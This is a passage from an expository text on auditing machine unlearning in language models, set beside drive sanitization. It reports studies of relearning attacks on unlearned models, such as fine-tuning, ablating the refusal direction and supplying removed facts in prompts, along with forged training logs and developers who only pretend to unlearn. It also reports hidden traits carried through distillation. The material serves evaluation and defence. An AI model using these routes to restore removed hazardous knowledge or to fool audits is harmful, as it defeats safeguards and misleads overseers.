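An auditor who has the weights can also examine the activations. Goel and colleagues tested whether these still reveal which texts belong to the forget set. For each text, let $Y$ be 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ and $U$ now be the activations in the original and the unlearned model. The information about $Y$ in the original model then has two parts:

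$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique information about membership in the forget set appears only in the original model's activations, so unlearning has removed it. The shared information appears in the activations of both the original and the unlearned model. Goel and colleagues call this residual knowledge, a narrower sense of the term than usual because it covers only membership in the forget set. They estimate it by training one simple classifier on each model's activations to recognize texts from the forget set, while pushing the two classifiers to agree. How well the classifiers predict under that constraint gives a lower bound on the shared information.

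The main tests used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. These results are for a Llama model with eight billion weights. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one trained only on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unique information (bits) | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
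| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 0.41 bits is a substantial amount. The retrained model's low score suggests that the audit does not detect membership information where there is none. This control works well on TOFU because its invented authors are all alike. If the forget set were about viruses and the retain set about cooking, a classifier could separate them by topic even in a model that had trained on neither.

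The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. The unique and shared parts should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same regardless of the unlearning method. In the table, they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so some of the difference between methods must come from the estimation.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether the score tracks successful recovery. They attacked the models by brief fine-tuning and by removing the internal direction that produces refusals, then compared the attacks' success rates with the scores.

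| Measure | Correlation with success of fine-tuning | Correlation with success of removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 0.60–0.71 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Membership inference | 0.39–0.51 | 0.24–0.44 |

The ranges cover three families of models. The audit did better than membership inference in every family, but its predictions were far from exact. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in success, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only a fifth.

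Because the estimate is a lower bound, a low score can't show that information has gone, though a high score is good evidence that it remains. RMU scored lowest for shared information in all three families, yet Deeb and Roger could recover most facts after RMU, including invented ones they had added by fine-tuning. An audit of activations may be poor at finding what the weights still hold after RMU, because RMU changes the activations themselves.

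### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether a record shaped them, because different data can lead to the same weights.

A training step usually averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Two batches with no examples in common can give nearly the same average, just as two groups of people can have the same average height. If a batch without Susan's record would have changed the weights in the same way as the batch that contained it, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which batch the developer used.

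A complete log of the training does not settle the question either. Such a log lists the weights $w_i$ before each step and the batch $x_i$ that the step used. An auditor repeats the step, written $g$, and accepts the entry if the result is close enough to the next recorded weights:

$$\|w_{i+1} - g(w_i, x_i)\| \le t.$$

The tolerance $t$ is necessary because different computers round numbers slightly differently. A dishonest developer could keep the old model and replace the logged batches that contain Susan's record with others that pass this check. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where the error per step was about one in a million with batches of 1,000 images. Larger batches made forging easier, because averaging over more examples makes batches more alike.

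Thudi and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the procedure, and that the developer must let an outsider check that procedure. They also argue that forging invalidates definitions that compare unlearned weights with retrained ones. This argument is convincing for a single set of weights but less damaging to $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, which concerns how often a procedure produces each model. Retraining with randomly chosen batches could reproduce the old weights, but it almost never would. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could manipulate the choice of batches, so even a certified method needs evidence that the developer used it.

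Forging may also be less practical than their experiment suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much results vary when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor with a strict tolerance could detect them. An exact forgery may be possible in theory, but it must consist of valid data, such as pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one is computationally infeasible even for simple models. Their results make a log more useful as evidence but don't help an auditor who has only the final weights.

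*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of the unlearning process. Publicly verifiable randomness selects the batches, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. Random selection does not help if another record has almost the same effect on the weights as the removed one, so the system also flags such records. They can exist without any cheating. If two people contributed nearly identical records and only one asks for deletion, even honest retraining will preserve most of what the model learned from the deleted record.

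### What a record of the process is worth

According to Thudi and colleagues, a credible claim of unlearning requires both a procedure that can remove the record's influence and evidence that the developer followed it. For a drive, NIST's completion status and certificates provide that evidence, but they don't help if the command itself doesn't work, as on drive B.

A trustworthy log of retraining is strong evidence that a record was removed, because removal means training the model without that record. A log of approximate unlearning is much weaker evidence. Even a perfect log of an RMU run would prove only that someone ran RMU, and relearning tests have shown that much of the targeted knowledge can survive it.

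A laboratory can open one drive, read its chips, and learn something about every drive with the same design and firmware. The result of unlearning, however, depends on the model, the forget set and the settings, so success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

The incentives also differ. An organization that discards a drive usually wants its data gone, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a company may gain by only pretending to unlearn, because it avoids the computation and any loss of performance. A person who asks for deletion is in much the same position as Morgan Stanley's customers, who depended on the firm's records and could not inspect its drives.

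One proposed check lets data owners test the model themselves. They add marked examples with wrong labels to their data before training, later request deletion, and see whether the model still gives marked inputs the planted labels. This resembles the fingerprints that Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote to solid-state drives. Suppose a model that has forgotten the marks gives the planted label 10% of the time, and one that retains them gives it 80% of the time. If the owner queries the model ten times with marked inputs and counts five or more planted labels as a failure to forget, the verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case, provided the answers are independent.

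That calculation assumes an honest company. Zhang and colleagues show that a dishonest one can pass both this check and a check of the retraining log while preserving information from the data it claims to have removed. Xue and colleagues describe weaknesses in other checks and warn that companies may publish only the results that look good. An outside auditor should therefore choose the tests before seeing any results.

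### Signs that someone has unlearned something

Erasing data can leave evidence of the erasure. An examiner can tell that someone wiped a used drive if it contains only zeros, because ordinary use does not leave a drive in that state. If the user erased only some files, examiners can look for traces of the wiping program, such as its settings or a record that it ran.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, looked for similar signs in language models. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with WMDP's hazardous questions as the forget set and general exam questions as the retain set. They then trained a classifier to distinguish models before and after unlearning by their answers and activations. It could detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy even from prompts unrelated to the removed material, and detection was easier in larger models. According to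 their slides, the signs were clearest in the activations just before the model's output, and classifiers trained on one model often worked on others.

The classifier compared unlearned models with the original model, but a retrained model would also differ from the original. Detecting a change therefore does not by itself show that unlearning fell short of retraining. To show that, the classifier would have to tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

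A detection rate of 90% can also produce many false alarms. If one model in 20 had been unlearned and the classifier were right 90% of the time about both unlearned and other models, only about a third of the models it flagged would really be unlearned. An examiner could reduce these errors by asking each model many questions, unless the classifier made the same mistake about every answer from an unfamiliar model.

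Signs of wiping on a discarded drive are usually harmless, and the owner may even want them as proof. Signs of unlearning in a published model could help an attacker decide where to try relearning or other attacks, and they matter more if they reveal what the developer removed. Chen and colleagues report that a model's output can also help show whether particular data belonged to the forget set. If a patient asks a clinic to remove a record from its model, the removal itself could then disclose the diagnosis.

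### What a clean audit shows

If an auditor finds no residual knowledge in a model, a test they didn't run might still reveal some. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) finds no universally accepted criteria, partly because researchers disagree about what unlearning should achieve.

When a test finds no remaining knowledge, the result means more if the auditor has checked that the test can detect knowledge that is present. For example, the forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether unlearning has merely hidden knowledge behind refusals. It removes the internal direction that controls refusals and looks for higher scores on WMDP biology questions. Before running this test, the writer checked that the chosen direction did control refusals. Without that check, an unchanged score might mean only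 that the writer had removed the wrong direction.

An auditor can estimate how often the tests succeed by running them on models in which someone has deliberately hidden knowledge. Let $s$ be the share of these models that the tests catch, and $p$ the probability, before the audit, that the model under examination has residual knowledge. If the tests never raise false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

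$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

If the probability that a model retains the knowledge is 50% before testing, a clean result lowers it to 17% if the tests catch 80% of models that retain the knowledge, but only to 41% if they catch 30%. This detection rate, $s$, is measured on models in which knowledge has been deliberately hidden. If that knowledge is easier to find than what real unlearning leaves behind, the estimate of $s$ will be too high and the audit will seem more reassuring than it is.

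## Leaving the data out: filtering, retraining and distillation

Gutmann wrote in his 1996 paper on erasing disks that the easiest solution is to make sure sensitive information never reaches the disk. He conceded that this was not practical for general data and recommended it mainly for encryption keys. When an operating system needs more memory, it moves some of what is in memory to a swap file on the disk, and software already existed that searched Windows swap files for keys. A program can keep a key out of the swap file by locking the memory that holds it, and locking a dozen one-kilobyte regions caused no noticeable slowdown.

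The advice works for keys because the program tracks exactly where they are. Developers who want to keep a subject out of a language model first have to find the documents about it among hundreds of millions of others. Models trained on filtered text learn the missing subject more slowly than most unlearned models relearn it, but anyone who has the missing text can still train them on it.

### Filtering the training text

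In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. To build a blocklist, they had another language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers in the WMDP forget set. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Software then searched the training documents for these terms, and about 92% of the documents passed.

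The strong filter removed every flagged document. A weaker version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training text. For the last 50 billion, it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, a smaller model that separates hazardous papers from other text, and kept those the classifier approved. Even the most computationally demanding filter tested added only 0.83% to the computation for training.

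| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on both tests of hazardous biology. The filtered models did no better when they rated each answer separately, but in multiple choice they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, probably because seeing the four choices together gives a model clues. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, but some clues probably remain.

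Filtering hardly affected general ability. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers then trained the finished models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with existing unlearning methods. Given Rosati and colleagues' experiments, however, slow relearning alone is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

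Another of their tests is better evidence of what the weights contained. They treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. They then trained it on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The hazardous knowledge soon came back, although the articles could not have taught it. The filtered models showed no sign of hidden knowledge, since the same training did not improve their scores.

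O'Brien and colleagues also tried something like overwriting. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This raised the filtered models' scores on several tests of hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

As Shumailov and colleagues had argued, a user can get around filtering by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included the abstract of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model, even with both safeguards, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such prompts.

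### The price of teaching the subject again

O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could restore these models' lost performance for less than $100. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the text in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good text to be the harder part for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

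That obstacle is much smaller for proteins, because most of the relevant data are public. Protein language models train on amino acid sequences much as other language models train on words. Maiwald and colleagues trained several, with up to three billion weights, on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

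If the filter caught everything, the filtered model is the reference model, so none of this relearning counts as residual knowledge. Filtering can therefore remove all the targeted data and still be a weak safeguard for published weights.

Training on data that the filter had allowed also restored some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

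### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one paragraph also discards its useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Rathi works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Like Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and they tried to preserve the rest of biology.

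They tested two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In removal, a blank marker also replaces the words, so the model never sees them. Their largest model trained with removal, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model could with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to using one-thirtieth of the computation. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

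The advantage over unlearning was less consistent. Compared with undoing the unlearning method RMU, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo removal, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. The second figure looks much weaker than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The studies used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery. Rathi and Radford also found that the gap widened with model size, and their largest model was only about a quarter the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

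It is also unclear how well filtering will work in much larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models recovered after training on a smaller fraction of their original training text. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins, although they trained each model only once.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text from a model's training data did not make it harder to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Apparently, it only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

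### What a filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set. Most of these documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of papers, from the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms. The set also included 1,027 web pages, but the researchers took these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about how much hazardous material the filter misses on the web.

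Even a 2% miss rate could matter. If one in a thousand of the 410 million documents in the main training set dealt with the unwanted subject, about 8,200 of them would get through. That is a third of the number of papers the researchers used to attack their models.

A model can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Their classifier for medical words also made mistakes. When they deliberately made a classifier less accurate, filtering became less effective, but a stricter threshold could make up for this, though it also removed more harmless text.

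One study suggests that a biological model kept some unwanted knowledge despite filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical model, fitted to Evo 2's activations on only 37 examples, could partly predict the virulence of influenza viruses. Its predictions were 77% better than those from a general language model's activations. This comparison can't show whether the filter missed something or Evo 2 learned general features of genomes that also apply to viruses. An unfiltered Evo 2 and one trained on no viruses at all would be better controls.

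Filtering also seems to work better on factual knowledge than on behavior such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small share of the documents, whereas producing toxic text requires no such knowledge.

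### The cost of starting again

A filter can't repair a model that has already trained on the unwanted text, so the developer has to discard the weights and train again. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours of processor time for each full training run. That would cost about $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same type of processor.

The cost grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with a hundred times as many weights and thirty times as much text would cost 3,000 times as much, or about $190 million. No developer would spend that to remove Susan's phone number, but a developer could collect many requests and handle them in the next planned training run, with the old model staying in use until then.

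### Training a new network on the old one's answers

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. For each piece of text, the teacher gives a probability $p_T(y)$ to every possible next token $y$, and the student gives $p_S(y)$. Training reduces the difference between them, usually measured as

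$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation to separate what a network does from what its weights contain. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the reference model in the same way.

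All three models now behaved like one that had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed as each other. A similar experiment, in which the models were to forget multiplication and division, gave the same result. An auditor who compared only the outputs would have passed the bilingual model, even with the perfect reference model to compare it to.

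In practice, a developer has no reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network. One such method, MaxEnt, trains the model to predict every token with equal probability on the forget set. The new network still processed Korean text during distillation, but the teacher's outputs could only train it to guess.

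These students resisted relearning far better than the suppressed models themselves, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on the retain set. The researchers tried ten learning rates in each attack and kept the most successful, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the resistance. Badly suppressed teachers produced less resistant students. In arithmetic, this happened with RMU, which left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on the forgotten operations, compared with 80% and 1% for MaxEnt.

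### Noise in place of a fresh start

Distilling into a new network costs about as much as training one. To save computation, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them, and then repaired the damage by distillation. They call the method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed weights and $N$ for random weights of the kind that a new network starts with, the student starts from

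$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ controls the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. When both settings are 1, the student is a completely new network. The researchers then distilled until the student reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or had gone through the training text once.

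More damage increased resistance and took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. For arithmetic, the benefits became noticeable at an $\alpha$ of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

The saving in computation is probably smaller, because the researchers counted training steps. Each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation if both networks are the same size. Distilling for 60% to 80% as many steps as retraining would then take about 80% to 107% as much computation. A clearer advantage is that someone has to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

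The method worked less well on a more realistic task, in which Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, using the WMDP questions. It slowed relearning in every setup but lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

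For this test, they multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. Shrinking the weights doesn't destroy information by itself, because anyone could divide by 0.75 and get the suppressed model back. Any real removal must have happened during the distillation that followed. Some of the resistance might also come from slower learning in general.

One of the paper's authors has since drawn a more sweeping conclusion, that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be impossible for current networks. On this view, removing an ability requires enough damage to destroy the structure behind it, and even heavy damage does not guarantee that the ability is gone. The author therefore recommends that developers apply unlearning just before a distillation they would carry out anyway. This is sensible advice, but the claim of impossibility goes beyond the experiments. Xiao and colleagues, for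 example, made unlearning largely withstand limited retraining without rebuilding the network.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' approach depends on the teacher's outputs not carrying the ability that its weights still hold. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that outputs can carry more than they appear to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

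A simpler experiment uses two networks, a teacher and a student, that start from the same weights. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, it also has "ghost" outputs, which play no part in its training. The student sees only random noise and learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs. It still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits, because the ghost outputs depend on internal weights that changed when the teacher learned the task.

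The explanation is a short calculation. Let $d$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. When the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

$$s = \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,d,$$

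where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the direction toward the teacher is

$$d \cdot s = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever text or images the researchers use. It moves them toward the teacher's unless the difference between the two sets of weights has no effect on the outputs in question. In this way the student can acquire abilities that the training data do not show.

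The calculation works only when the two networks are close enough for the same $J$ to describe both, and it covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the student may drift away from the teacher in later steps, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. A student with a different starting point may match the same outputs with quite different weights.

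### How far the effect reaches

In language models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training and in 13% when they were missing, compared with 9% before training.

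*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in three language models when all their weights were trained. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers also destroys the signal.

These results are only partly reassuring about UNDO. Its distillation changes all the weights, and changing all the weights prevented transfer in the language experiments. But it also trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry much more information than a list of sampled numbers and are closer to the ghost outputs. Transfer also occurred in the digit experiment, which didn't use LoRA, so LoRA can't explain every case.

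The calculation above also applies to a partly randomized student. At the start of UNDO, the difference between teacher and student is

$$d = \alpha\,(\theta - \beta N).$$

With a small $\alpha$, the student starts close to the teacher, and the first distillation steps should pull its weights back toward the teacher's, which still contain the suppressed ability. Old knowledge could therefore survive in whatever the noise left intact, or return as distillation repairs the damage. With a large $\alpha$, less of the old network survives, and the calculation no longer guarantees a pull toward it. Lee and colleagues found that resistance rises with $\alpha$, which is consistent with both effects and doesn't distinguish between them.

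The same concern applies to ordinary distillation. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that students often perform better if they start from weights derived from the teacher's. A developer who wants to keep one of the teacher's abilities out of the student has a reason not to start from those weights, even though the student may perform worse overall.

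### Copying files to a clean disk

The storage equivalent of distillation is copying only the wanted files to a new disk. The new disk holds no trace of the other files, because each file can be copied without reading its neighbors. Some backup programs instead copy a disk sector by sector, including the remains of deleted files. A student that starts from the teacher's weights is more like this kind of copy. A partly randomized student is more like the old disk after someone has overwritten part of it and restored the wanted files.

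Even a student that starts from random weights is not quite like a clean disk, because every answer from the teacher depends on weights that also serve other purposes. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that students could learn about items a teacher had memorized, even when the researchers had kept those items out of the students' training. The information came through the teacher's probabilities for other items. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students can pick up some of a teacher's knowledge of subjects missing from their training data, though they lose it easily.

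In both studies, the teacher had not undergone unlearning first. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the new network imitated a teacher that had never learned Korean, so there was nothing to leak. Their later students learned from teachers whose ability had been suppressed but not removed, and several of these students relearned it almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. Any leak in those cases was therefore too small to show clearly in a 500-step relearning test.

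## Removing a key, a module or a whole model

Filtering and distillation keep unwanted material out of a new network. Developers can also plan for removal by making the material depend on one small part that they can remove later. On an encrypted drive, that part is a key of 16 or 32 bytes. Researchers have also built neural networks with removable parts. In small models, the best of these networks resist relearning about as well as filtered models do. But removing the part achieves little if someone has kept a copy.

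### How cryptographic erase works

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores, even if the owner never sets a password. It generates a random data key $K$ and uses it to turn the data $D$ into unreadable ciphertext $C$. A wrapping key $P$ then encrypts the data key itself:

$$C = E_K(D), \qquad W = E_P(K).$$

The drive stores $C$ and $W$. To read a file, it uses $P$ to recover $K$ from $W$, and then $K$ to recover $D$ from $C$. Many drives calculate $P$ from the owner's password. When the password changes, the drive has to wrap $K$ again, but $C$ can stay the same.

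Cryptographic erase destroys either the data key, including its wrapped copy $W$, or the wrapping key $P$. The ciphertext remains, even in the stale pages of a solid-state drive that overwriting can't reach, but nobody can decrypt it. If $P$ comes from a password, the drive should destroy $W$ as well, because someone who learns the password could calculate $P$ again. According to NIST's July 2025 draft, the operation typically takes a fraction of a second. For cloud storage, where customers can't access the physical drives, it may be the only practical way to purge data.

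NIST measures the protection by the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm. In the final version of the guide, it asks for at least 128 bits of strength, according to BitRaser. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. This estimate assumes that the drive generated its key at random. If a faulty generator could produce only four billion different keys, a machine testing a million per second would find the right one in about an hour.

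### Finding every copy of the key

NIST's draft rules out cryptographic erase as a purge if the owner stored sensitive data on the device and then turned on encryption without sanitizing it first, or if nobody knows whether this happened. On a solid-state drive, encrypting an existing file writes the ciphertext to new pages and may leave the unencrypted original on the old ones, where it stays readable even after the key is destroyed.

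The owner also has to know where the device keeps its keys, be able to sanitize those places, and account for every copy. If copies are in a backup or in escrow, where another party holds them for emergencies, the draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase unless the organization is highly confident about how and where it managed them. In its summary of the final version, NIST mentions new guidance on when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable".

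Reading a drive back after it has switched to a new key doesn't show that the old key is gone. The drive may return nonsense from every address even if the old key is still stored on it.

In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of nine drive models from three manufacturers that together made about 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They rated five models as compromised: the Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300, and Samsung's portable T3 and T5. The SanDisk X600 was probably compromised. The security of the Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO depended on how the owner had set them up, and only the Samsung 950 PRO was probably safe.

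The worst flaw was that the data key did not depend on the password. The firmware only compared the password with a stored value before releasing the key, so someone who altered the firmware's behavior could skip the check. Some designs could also use one data key for the whole drive, even though each region should have had its own. On the 840 EVO, setting a password could leave an older, unprotected copy of the key in the flash memory, because wear leveling moved the key to a new location. Samsung told the researchers that later models store the key at a fixed location.

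Meijer and van Gastel studied attacks by thieves who take a locked drive, so their results don't measure how often cryptographic erase fails. If the firmware destroys every copy of the data key, a weak password check no longer matters, but a leftover copy defeats the erasure. Where the key doesn't depend on the password, discarding a locked drive without telling anyone the password leaves the data recoverable.

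Standard compliance tests missed these flaws because they check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands. In statements collected in 2019 by CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, Samsung advised owners of portable drives to update the firmware, while Seagate said its drives were not affected. Microsoft changed a preview version of Windows so that its BitLocker software no longer left encryption to the drive by default.

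NIST's draft disagrees somewhat with Meijer and van Gastel about where encryption should happen. The draft favors encrypting in the drive, because the drive's controller can reach the exact location of its key, while software often stores keys in ordinary files. Meijer and van Gastel favor encrypting in software, because outsiders can inspect it. An owner can use both from the first day and destroy both sets of keys when retiring the drive, so that one bad design alone does not expose the data.

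### Retraining one shard in ten

While an encrypted drive makes all its data depend on a key, SISA training limits how much of a machine-learning system depends on any one record. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described the method in the 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning*. SISA stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

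Suppose a company splits a million records into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. When a customer asks it to remove a record, the company discards the model trained on that record's shard and trains a new one on the remaining 99,999 records. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so the company does about a tenth of the work of full retraining, and the result is as free of the record as if it had retrained all ten.

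Slicing can reduce retraining further. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the company saves the weights before adding each one. If the record is in the eighth of ten slices, training can resume from the weights saved just before that slice. In a simple version where the model reads each slice once, it retrains on only 29,999 records, or 3% of the data. Removing a record from the first slice requires retraining on the whole shard.

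The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $k$ requests fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^k\right).$$

With ten shards, a batch of ten requests affects 6.5 shards on average, and a batch of 30 affects 9.6. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' observation that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

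In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on records of shopping purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. SISA was much less effective on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. It handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had too little data to learn from.

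Starting every shard's model from one already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. But sharding doesn't help anyone whose record was in that other data, because every shard's model inherits what the starting model learned from it.

### Confining a subject to removable neurons

SISA suits individual records, which a developer can assign to a shard. A subject such as virology is spread over many documents, and separate models can't easily share what they learn. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single network but controls which weights each piece of text can change. All the neurons still contribute to predictions during training. When the training software traces an error on text about the unwanted subject back through the network, it blocks or weakens the correction everywhere except in a chosen group of neurons, which the developer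 deletes after training.

The researchers first tried this on children's stories, with a model of 28 million weights. The unwanted stories, a fifth of them all, were those that mentioned forests, woodlands or trees. When the researchers labeled all of these, filtering them out of the training data produced the model that best resisted relearning. Gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU once they allowed for the general damage it did to the model. When they labeled only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing did better than filtering. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse the model became.

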